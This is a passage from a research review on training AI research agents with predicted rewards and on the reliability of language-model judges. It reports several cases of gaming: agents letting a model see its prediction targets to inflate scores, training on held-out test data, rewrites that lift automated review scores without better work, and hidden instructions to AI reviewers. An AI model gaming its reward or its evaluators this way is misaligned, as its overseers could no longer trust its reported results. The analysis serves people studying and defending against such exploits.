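Gu and colleagues removed each part of the policy trained for Terra, one at a time, and used Terra to choose between ideas from the full and reduced versions.

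| Part removed | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 times (91%) |
| Taste reward | 51 of 76 times (67%) |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 times (59%) |

In the first row, the policy was trained without the quality judge. Its reward was a prediction of Terra's preferences, with checks only on format and length, and Terra then rejected its ideas nine times out of ten. The reward model had correctly predicted 77% of Terra's preferences among ideas from ordinary language models. This looks like overoptimization, since the reward model was accurate on those ideas but inaccurate on ideas from a policy trained on its predictions. Gu and colleagues didn't compare this policy with the starting model, so training may still have improved it.

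The taste reward clearly helped, since 51 wins out of 76 is unlikely to be luck. The evidence for neutral rewriting is weaker. If it made no difference, a result at least as lopsided as 45 to 31 would occur more than one time in ten. This doesn't show that wording is harmless, because the quality judge stayed in place and already penalized unsupported claims. Gu and colleagues didn't remove both protections together.

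Two researchers judged only the comparison with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. One preferred their own trained policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined rate is 60% (95% interval about 47% to 72%), so the trained policies may be no better than GPT-4.1 by human standards. Terra also preferred its policy's ideas to the starting model's in 60 of 76 pairs, but neither researcher made that comparison.

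### Rubrics taken from papers

The best evidence from human evaluation for a trained policy comes from a reward based on rubrics rather than predicted reception. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract from each published paper a research goal and ten things that a good plan for that goal must do. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools, and its rubric required a plan to specify when automatic revision of the instructions should stop.

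The policy receives only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the starting model checks the plan against the rubric. An item counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan meets it and also follows all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward is the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan is too long.

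The grader is no stronger than the initial policy, but its task is easier. Checking whether a plan includes a stopping rule takes less skill than realizing that the plan needs one. A citation predictor lacks this advantage because it has no more information about an idea's future than the policy does.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours reviewing plans for 100 goals, comparing those written before training with those written after. Three experts judged each pair.

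| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is stronger evidence than the votes of language models, and it compares the trained policy with its own starting point. But the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the experts found the trained plans harder to carry out. The grader was also poor at recognizing wasted effort. Its ratings of the plans' efficiency rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, fell.

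The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps: the training grader's kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. The later plans also contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. A developer training on predicted citations could also use a second predictor to decide which version to keep, but only if it doesn't share the first one's errors.

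A rubric can also be used to grade finished experiments. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an agent called Faraday receives a published paper with one figure removed and must recreate the figure by running the experiments. The judge has the original figure, which the agent never sees. An agent that made up its data would have to guess the right answer to earn a high reward, whereas CycleResearcher could choose whichever result looked best.

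### Language models judging language models

Apart from the rubric study, these results were evaluated mainly by language models. This weakens the evidence most when the same model supplies both the reward and the test score, as with CycleReviewer's 5.36. Tong et al., Kale et al. and Goel et al. used different models for reward and testing, which guards against the quirks of a single model but not against preferences that language models share.

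The TIGER ratings show how large these shared preferences can be. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas Gemini would prefer 91% of the time, but its accuracy for the two human researchers was 54% and 46%, about the same as guessing. The reward model trained on Terra's ratings predicted the researchers' choices more accurately, at 67% and 62%, but the reward models trained on each researcher's ratings predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only two researchers, and the models trained on their ratings weren't given the literature reviews that the others were. Still, a policy could get much higher ratings from a panel of language models without appealing more to people.

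Agreement between judges can also be misleading. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had language models review 75 papers from five AI research systems. Gemini's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.91, and they take this as validation of automated review. But 60 of the papers came from four systems whose work nearly always got the lowest possible score from both models. Among the 15 papers from the fifth system, the two models' published scores correlate at only about 0.17. The models agreed that this system was better than the rest but hardly agreed on which of its papers were best, which is the kind of judgement GRPO needs.

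Gemini and Claude both gave every CycleResearcher paper a score of 1 out of 5, which placed it among the four lowest-scoring systems. This isn't good evidence against Weng and colleagues' training, because Ravideshik and Kejriwal list GPT-4o as the model that wrote the papers.

Agreement with people is also weak. Goel and colleagues had three leading language models compare the same plans as the experts. The models' majority verdicts matched the experts' with a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the experts and the models each chose the trained plan for 70% of goals, they would agree on about 70% of goals at that kappa, compared with 58% by chance. Both groups can therefore conclude that training helped while often disagreeing about which plans it helped.

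In the HindSight study, Jiang had a language model rate generated ideas for impact and checked whether the ideas resembled later papers. Ideas written without access to any literature scored higher than the others (8.17 against 7.87), but fewer of them resembled a later paper (42% against 81%). Jiang warns that training on such ratings could produce ideas that sound impressive but have little substance.

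For the ideas based on literature, feasibility was the only rating that rose with later success, with a correlation of 0.25. Goel and colleagues' trained plans also did worst on feasibility. The correlation may partly reflect how Jiang measured success, since a method that resembles real papers will tend to favour practical ideas. But by that measure, a policy that gains on impact and loses on feasibility would be getting worse.

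### What a decisive test would look like

A convincing test would judge a trained policy's ideas by outcomes that no language model decides. A developer could start with three policies: the original model, one trained with a citation predictor, and one trained with the same predictor before that predictor had learned anything about citations. Each would propose ideas for the same prompts, and an editor would rewrite them all in the same neutral style. Research teams would carry out the ideas with equal budgets, without knowing which policy had proposed them, and write up every result, including the failures. Human reviewers would score the papers, and the developer would count their citations over the following years.

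The number of pairs needed depends on how much the training helps. If the trained policy's idea had the better outcome in 81.5% of pairs, as Tong and colleagues' judges predicted, about 18 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true figure were 60%, it would take about 194 pairs, or 388 projects. At 15 hours per project, AI agents would need about 5,800 hours of running time, which a developer could spread over many machines. The human reviews would probably be harder to arrange.

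The test should compare the best ideas as well as the averages. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained a policy by running each idea and using the measured result as the reward. The policy converged on simple ideas, which raised the average result but not the best one.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run such a test on a policy trained on predicted reviews or citations, though a few have done parts of it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a system whose idea generator was trained on predicted novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, using reward models built from reviews of 4,271 conference papers. The system then implemented its ideas in code, and performance rose by an average of 44.2%, compared with 39.7% for an earlier version without this training. But the earlier version ran on GPT-4 and the later one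 on Claude 3.7, so the stronger model could account for the whole difference.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate research proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers, without a reward, and measured how closely the models' new proposals matched papers from 2025. The best model scored 69.7 out of 100, up from 63.0 before training. Each research question came from one of the 2025 papers, so the question already contained part of the answer. The untrained model scored 62.6 when given only the question, without other literature.

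Graduate students with reviewing experience also compared the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers. Each kind won 25 comparisons, and 10 were ties. Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent, with some human help, carry out two of the model's highest-scoring proposals. One, which prompts a model to try several styles of reasoning, raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.17%. The other, a method for merging models, also worked. These results show that the trained model can produce usable ideas, but nobody carried out the untrained model's proposals for comparison.

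A cheaper test would use historical data. A developer could train a citation predictor and a policy only on papers from before some date, starting from a language model whose training data also ends before then. The trained and untrained policies would propose ideas, and the developer would look up whether researchers later pursued them and how many citations the resulting papers received. Jiang's method could do this with little change, and he suggests using such scores as a training target.

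A vague idea can match many papers, so the test would have to measure how specific the ideas are. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of this kind, raises the same concern and notes that a match does not indicate an idea's scientific value. The developer would also need to treat the quality of unmatched ideas as unknown, not bad, and have researchers try a random sample of them. Otherwise the test would favour a policy that proposes work researchers were already about to do.

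## Agents trained on predicted experimental results

Experimental results in machine learning allow a more direct comparison of predicted and measured rewards than any other outcome. A developer can train one agent on predicted results and another on measured ones, then give both new tasks and run everything they produce. This is much faster than finding out whether training on predicted citations improves research, which would take years.

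The comparison probably makes forecasts look better than they are. A machine-learning experiment usually produces a numerical result, often within hours, and leaves a record that a predictor can learn from. Forecasts of replication have none of these advantages.

### Which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting test built from conference papers. Each question describes two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The predictor must pick the method that did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. The test has 1,585 pairs, and at least one method in each pair appeared after June 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends.

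GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with a tool that finds and summarizes older papers. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 older pairs raised the score to 77%. Wen and colleagues show the model each pair in both orders and count inconsistent answers as wrong, as Tong and colleagues did for citations, so some of the improvement may come from more consistent answers. If the fine-tuned system saw each pair only once, its accuracy would be between 77% and 88.5%.

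Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on language-processing topics they knew well. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right for 29 (64.4%). The 95% intervals are 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system, so the system's lead could be due to chance. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if they had voted at random. The random figure is above 50% because each person's own vote helps decide the majority.

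Further tests checked whether the system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea didn't mislead it, and its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. A language model then suggested other features the system might favour, and 289 more tests followed. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 68.5% when it had less. For ideas tailored to a specific task, the figures were 80.6% and 62.0%.

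Some of these preferences may be justified, since specialized methods may work better, but a policy in training could exploit them by adding a favoured feature to every idea.

The last test used 33 unpublished ideas, about half of them from a language model. Researchers had tested each idea against an existing method, and the system had to predict whether the idea did better. It was right for 21 of them (63.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 78%. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the ideas beat the existing method. If 21 of them didn't, always predicting failure would have been as accurate as the system.

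### Forecasts based on past experiments

Published papers contain little information about failed experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave language models the records of 2,653 experiments, including changes that had made results worse. The experiments covered nine settings, most of which involved training small language models, and took about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

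The main predictor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, without further training. It read a description of a proposed change and forecast how much the change would help. Its forecasts had an average rank correlation with the measured results of 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same setting. If forecasts and results follow a normal distribution, this is equivalent to an increase from 68% to 79% in the share of pairs ranked correctly.

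Records from other settings also raised the average correlation across five settings from 0.63 to 0.73. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62), so past results mattered more than the choice of model.

Past results can also mislead a predictor. One simple method, which copied the outcomes of the most similar past experiments, predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve a small model called Nanochat because similar changes had helped other models. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Claude had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035 without seeing any records of past experiments.

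Good forecasts help when an agent can't test everything. Wang and colleagues had Claude choose three of 16 proposed changes to test. Giving Claude records from the same setting made its average loss from missing the best change 58% smaller.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how close such forecasts come to the best possible. They took 1,173 experiments by people and AI agents, gave language models the earlier experiments from the same project, and asked them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores. If scores in a project usually move by two points and a forecast is off by one point, its scaled error is 0.5.

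| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Know the experiment's true average score | 0.211 |

The last row isn't zero because the same experiment gives different scores when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this variation by running 24 experiments nine times each. They report that language models have closed about half of the gap between the first row and the last, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the stronger baseline in the second row, the models have closed about 43% of the gap.

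The forecasting error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, but models have improved much faster at choosing which experiments to run. In the main part of TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human experts with less than half the computing time. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An agent can apparently get much better at experimenting without getting much better at forecasting, perhaps because it can run an experiment and learn from the result.

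### Ideas rated before and after someone tried them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well people judge research ideas from written descriptions. They used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from researchers and 24 from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 103 hours carrying out the project and writing a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers. Neither group knew where the ideas came from. Si and colleagues then compared the reviews with ratings that experts had given the written ideas in an earlier study.

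| Average rating out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, on paper | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after execution | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, on paper | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after execution | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were at first rated well above the human ideas but ended up rated below them. With only 43 ideas, the final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings.

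Experts reading a proposal tended to assume that the method would work, which is a more likely explanation for the drop than poor execution. After execution, nearly all the reviewers discussed the measured results, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop because the researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and reviewers found both groups of papers about equally faithful to the original ideas. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests, but leaving out those six didn't change the result.

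GRPO would cancel out a general tendency to overrate AI ideas, but not errors in ranking them, and experts' ratings before execution ranked them poorly. Among the AI ideas, effectiveness ratings before and after execution correlated at 0.17, and overall ratings at −0.09. With 24 ideas, the confidence interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so experts may have some skill at ranking them. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers such correlations.

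Tong, Kale, Gu and their colleagues all tested their trained policies using ratings of ideas that nobody had carried out. Si and colleagues' result is a strong reason not to treat higher ratings as evidence of better research, even when the raters are human experts. But the size of the drop may not apply to current systems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and all the ideas were about prompting.

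### Training on predictions alone

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and measured rewards in training. Their agents write programs for past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model from a dataset. The reward is the percentile that a program would reach among the competition's human entries.

Running one program can take up to 20 minutes on its own graphics processor (GPU). Yang and colleagues instead used a language model, called a world model, to read the program and predict what would happen if it ran. The world model was a copy of the untrained agent, so the agent couldn't improve by learning from a stronger model. It checked eight things, such as whether the program referred to a missing file, whether it would finish in time, and how good its method was. It then returned a score and, if it predicted a crash, a realistic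 error message. The agent could use this feedback to revise its program.

Yang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on 45 competitions from a collection called MLE-Dojo. They tested the agents on 14 other MLE-Dojo competitions and 60 tasks from a second collection, DSBench. In these tests, they actually ran every program.

| Average percentile | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, DSBench |
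|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.3 | 9.6 | 17.1 | 23.9 |
| Trained on predictions alone | 12.9 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| Trained on real runs | 15.2 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Trained on predictions corrected with some real runs | 16.4 | 21.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Training the 4B agent on real runs raised its MLE-Dojo score from 7.3 to 15.2, a gain of 7.9 points. Training it on predictions alone raised the score to 12.9, a gain of 5.6 points, or 71% as much. In the other three comparisons, predictions alone produced 71%, 70% and 56% of the gain from real runs. Training on predictions alone took 269 GPU-hours instead of 883 for the smaller agent (70% less) and 330 instead of 1,174 for the larger one (72% less).

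This is the clearest evidence that a forecast can be a useful reward. The agents learned from a predictor no more capable than they were at the start, and their programs did better on real tests. But training on predictions alone did worse than training on real runs in all four comparisons. The comparisons use only two trained agents per method and have no margins of error, so the exact shares are uncertain.

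### Bias, noise and the limit on training

Yang and colleagues divide a predicted score into three parts:

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is one attempt at a task, $r$ is its true score, $b$ is the predictor's bias, and $\xi$ is noise. Suppose a program's true score is 0.40, and repeated predictions for it average 0.55. The bias is then +0.15, and a single prediction of 0.60 has noise of +0.05. Averaging many predictions removes the noise but leaves the bias.

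They then prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best achievable policy. After $T$ updates,

$$G_T \le (1-c_1\gamma)^T G_0 + c_2 B^2 + c_3\gamma V.$$

$G_T$ is the gap between the best achievable average score and the policy's expected score, and $G_0$ is the same gap before training. $\gamma$ is the size of each update, $B$ is the largest bias on any attempt, and $V$ is the variance of the updates, which grows with the noise. The positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the policy and the task.

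The first term shrinks with longer training, and the third shrinks with smaller updates. The second contains neither $T$ nor $\gamma$, so neither change reduces it, but halving the bias cuts it to a quarter.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller. For example, if the predictor overrates every attempt in a group by the same amount, the error cancels, so $B$ could be large without causing harm. The proof also assumes that training can't get stuck at a mediocre policy when a better one exists, which nobody can guarantee for a language model.

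### Correcting the predictions with real runs

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues actually run the programs in about 10% of the groups. They use the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into expected real scores. If programs with a predicted score of 0.6 average 0.4 when run, the curve converts 0.6 to 0.4. They refit the curve as training goes on.

They also give the groups with real results more weight. The weight is

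$$1 + \frac{\text{current mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error at the end of a warm-up period}},$$

with a maximum of 4. It therefore starts at 2 after the warm-up and rises if the corrected predictions get worse. If one group in eight has real results, a weight of 2 gives it 2/9, or 22%, of the total weight in the update, and a weight of 4 gives it 36%.

The curve can never slope downwards, so it can't reverse the order of two predictions. Suppose one kind of program has a true score of 0.5 and a predicted score of 0.5, while another has a true score of 0.3 and a predicted score of 0.6. If both kinds are equally common, the best curve assigns 0.4 to each. The predictions then favor neither kind, and only the groups with real results can train the policy to prefer the better one.

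Yang and colleagues prove that the correction eventually removes the bias, but they assume that a higher true score always brings a higher average prediction. A predictor that overrates one kind of program breaks this assumption, and a policy can exploit this kind of error. Their curve still helps with other errors because their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order of the scores.

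Both corrections contributed to the result. For the 4B agent on MLE-Dojo, mixing real and predicted rewards without either correction gave an average percentile of 13.5, hardly better than predictions alone. Adding only the weights raised it to 14.9, and adding only the curve raised it to 15.7. Using both raised it to 16.4 and took only 286 GPU-hours.

Surprisingly, corrected predictions beat training entirely on real runs, at 15.2. The theory doesn't explain this, because all else being equal, replacing real results with predictions can only add bias and noise. The difference may be luck, or predictions may sometimes contain information that a measured reward lacks. Yang and colleagues also trained a robot arm, where the real reward was only success or failure at the end of a task, while a predictor estimated progress at eight points along the way. The robot succeeded 37.4% of the time before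 this training, 38.3% after training on real rewards, 39.2% after training on predictions and 41.2% with both. When every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same real reward, but a forecast of progress can still show which attempt came closest.

### Testing the predictor's favourites

A fixed predictor can do much worse than Yang and colleagues' did. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to propose changes to how small language models learn. Testing each proposal means training a model from scratch. They estimate that testing 25,600 proposals, about as many as one training run of the agent needs, would take 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

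They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict the gain from each proposal, after giving it the results of 100 real experiments. The policy was Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba. In one version of the training, the predictor kept the same 100 results throughout. After 16 steps, it put 72% of pairs of the policy's proposals in the right order. After 128 steps, it ordered only 37% correctly, so its rewards tended to favour the worse of two proposals.

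For example, the predictor expected one change to an optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, to improve Nanochat by 0.7 to 1.25 on a standardized scale. The change actually made the model worse by 1.46, but its share of the policy's proposals for Nanochat rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

In the main version, Lin and colleagues paused training three times to run the proposals that the predictor rated highest and add the measured results to its records. The first batch exposed the bad optimizer change, whose share of proposals fell to 8%. The predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. Lin and colleagues ran only 100 extra experiments, about one for every 250 of the roughly 24,600 proposals that the predictor rated.

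The trained policy was tested by running its proposals for model-training tasks it hadn't seen. The table gives the results for conventional language models, which write one word or word fragment at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Best of four proposals | Share that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
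| Untrained policy with 300 past results | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Policy trained on corrected predictions | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

The trained policy's average gain was almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol, the much larger model that supplied its rewards. But the policy did better in only 52% of the 60 test situations, so its advantage comes from larger gains rather than more frequent success. The project cost about $56,000, including $40,000 for real experiments and predictions.

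The choice of proposals to run seems to matter. When Lin and colleagues ran random proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. When they gave the predictor 100 extra results at the start and never updated it, the gain was 14.8. Updating the predictor on random proposals' results oddly did worse than not updating it, so some of these differences may reflect luck in individual training runs.

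Running the highest-rated proposals is a good way to find ideas that the predictor overrates, which are the ones that training would reinforce. It won't find the ones the predictor underrates, because nobody runs them. If the predictor wrongly gives an unusual idea a low rating, the policy will learn to stop proposing it. A developer could run a few randomly chosen proposals alongside the highest-rated ones, much as Holzmeister and colleagues did in their decision market.

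Unlike Yang and colleagues' curve, Lin and colleagues' method can reverse the order of two proposals, because the predictor reads the new results and can change its predictions for a whole type of idea. It isn't clear why Yang and colleagues' uncorrected predictor held up so much better than Lin and colleagues' fixed one. Reading a program may reveal most of the errors that would crash it, whereas the effect of a new optimizer is harder to predict. A longer training run might also have exposed more of the predictor's weaknesses.

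Developers can take a similar precaution when they use a predictor for search without training the agent. In *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a program for real when the predictor's confidence is low, and whenever the predicted score would be a new record. The predictor is a small model fine-tuned on about 497,000 Kaggle programs and their output. On new programs for the same competitions, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training.

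Lin and colleagues' policy improved when trained with a predictor that was 61% to 69% accurate. Machine forecasts of replication score similarly, with a median AUC of 0.66 in the second round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge, although that figure comes from comparing papers on different subjects. The larger obstacle is keeping such a predictor accurate during training. Running 100 replications at $40,000 each would cost $4 million, and the results would arrive long after the training run had ended.

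### When the measured result is the reward

Measured results also have flaws as a reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, from a Stanford group that included Si, describes a system that turns written ideas into code and runs the experiments. Training Qwen3-30B with the measured results as the reward improved the average result but not the best one, because the model converged on a few easy ideas. Its reasoning also became shorter.

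A reward for average performance can train an agent to propose only safe ideas, even when every measurement is correct. Suppose a safe idea always gives a gain of 1, while a bold one gives 8 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The bold idea's average gain is 0.8, so training favours the safe one. But trying 50 different bold ideas would give a 99.5% chance of at least one gain of 8. An agent that always proposes the safe idea will never find that gain, and science often benefits more from one large success than from many small ones.

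The measured result also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for one of the two research problems, 84% of them ran successfully. When GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas for the same problem, 42% did. A good idea gets no reward if the coding model can't implement it, which may be one reason the policy shifted towards simple ideas.

An agent can also exploit the measurement itself. While the Stanford group was developing the system, models several times changed a language model's design so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which improved its score without making it any better. The group then fixed the test procedure and kept it out of the agent's reach. Jaffe and Sherburn also found rule violations, most often training on data reserved for testing, but none in the final submissions of the newest models.

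The loss of variety may be avoidable. The Stanford group used the same system to guide a search, in which a language model was given earlier ideas with their results and proposed both variations and new directions. In one task, the search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics questions from 48.0% to 69.4% within ten rounds. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. These searches used stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison with training isn't exact.

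Lin and colleagues addressed the problem during training. Their reward includes a bonus for proposals that differ from the rest of the group and ranks repeated proposals below all new ones that the system can implement. The score of the best of four proposals rose from 11.4 to 23.4, and the average also rose. This suggests that a policy can learn to make better proposals on average without losing its most ambitious ones. However, they don't report a test without the bonus, and the best of four is a much easier target than the best of hundreds.

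## What happens to the score when only the writing changes

An agent that writes its own papers controls both the experiments and the wording, and changing the wording takes much less work. To measure how much wording alone affects the score, researchers have a language model rewrite a paper's prose without changing its findings, then give both versions to the same automated reviewer. If the new version scores higher, an agent trained on these scores could gain the difference as reward without doing better research.

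Automated reviewers are noisy, so a second review of an unchanged paper can also give a higher score. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six language models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about half a point out of 10 for four of the models, and 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good study therefore also re-reviews the unedited papers, or rewrites each paper in opposite directions and compares the rewrites. The second design is closer to GRPO, which compares drafts with one another rather than with an original.

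### Rewriting whole papers

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. They did this for 60 ICLR papers under 24 conditions, combining four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Each rewrite cost about $0.25. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting. A visible rewrite like this breaks no rule, whereas most conferences forbid the hidden instructions to AI reviewers that some authors have put in their papers.

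Hatzel and colleagues suspected that these prompts had encouraged more than cosmetic changes. In their own test, they took their 984 language-processing papers through ten rounds of review and editing, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor.

| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same paper reviewed again) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
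| A prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edit, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any editing, so the edits explain only part of the 36%. The effect was statistically significant but small. The prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' had an even smaller effect, which was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at the stricter 0.001 that Hatzel and colleagues had chosen.

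Letting the model invent evidence raised scores less than cosmetic editing did. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented material contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much. They caution that they didn't test the edited papers on human reviewers or on other models, so the gains may not carry over to either.

### Confident and cautious wording

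Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed one feature of the writing at a time. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected, once confidently and once cautiously. They also made one version with features typical of native English writers and one with features typical of non-native writers, both grammatically correct.

All six reviewers scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7 depending on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference. It scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious one higher for 6%, and both the same for the rest. If a policy wrote two drafts that differed only in this way, GRPO would reinforce the confident draft 40% of the time and the cautious one 6% of the time. Sonnet's scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, so agreement with people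 doesn't protect a reward model from this problem.

Most of the score difference between the confident and cautious versions seems to be a penalty for caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedging words (such as "may" and "suggests") per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8, and the cautious versions 13.6. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. A policy that already writes like a typical researcher therefore has less to gain from sounding more confident than this difference suggests. The larger effect would be a lower score for a policy that honestly reports many doubts.

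Whether the writing style was native or non-native made little difference, and no reviewer had a significant preference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the test could detect a preference by telling the reviewers to give language style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

Giving confident writing a higher score may be reasonable when people write the papers, because researchers may hedge when their results are weak. But an agent can leave out the hedges even when its results are weak.

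### Six rhetorical features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, compared six features of scientific writing. They chose 120 ICLR papers spread evenly over the range of human scores. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper to have more of each feature and, separately, less of it. Five models then reviewed all the versions. The table gives the average change from the original score, in points out of 10.

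| Feature | More of it | Less of it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

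The first three features matter most. Changing the emphasis on evidence from low to high raised the share of reviews scoring at least 6, roughly a weak acceptance, by 13 percentage points. The increase was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. As with confidence, reviewers penalized modest claims about novelty and scope more than they rewarded bold ones.

Papers with low original scores tended to gain from rewriting, and those with high scores tended to lose. When the rewrite put more emphasis on evidence, papers that a reviewer had first scored from 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those first scored from 8 to 10 lost 0.19.

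Much of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. A very low score is often partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be higher even if the paper hasn't changed. Suppose scores average 6 and two reviews of the same paper correlate at 0.8. We would then expect a paper that first scored 3 to score 3.6 the second time, and one that first scored 9 to score 8.4. A score near the top of the scale also has little room to rise.

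Two of Li and colleagues' results support this explanation. Among the papers with the lowest AI scores, versions rewritten in the unfavourable direction also gained points on average. The pattern also almost disappears when the papers are grouped by their human scores, which don't depend on chance variation in the AI scores. In a test that changed all six features in the favourable direction at once, the average change ranged from +1.42 for the papers with the lowest AI scores to −0.88 for those with the highest, but stayed between +0.10 and +0.28 when the papers were grouped by human score. There is therefore little reason to think that rewriting mainly helps weak papers or that it doesn't affect good ones.

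### Different models and repeated rewriting

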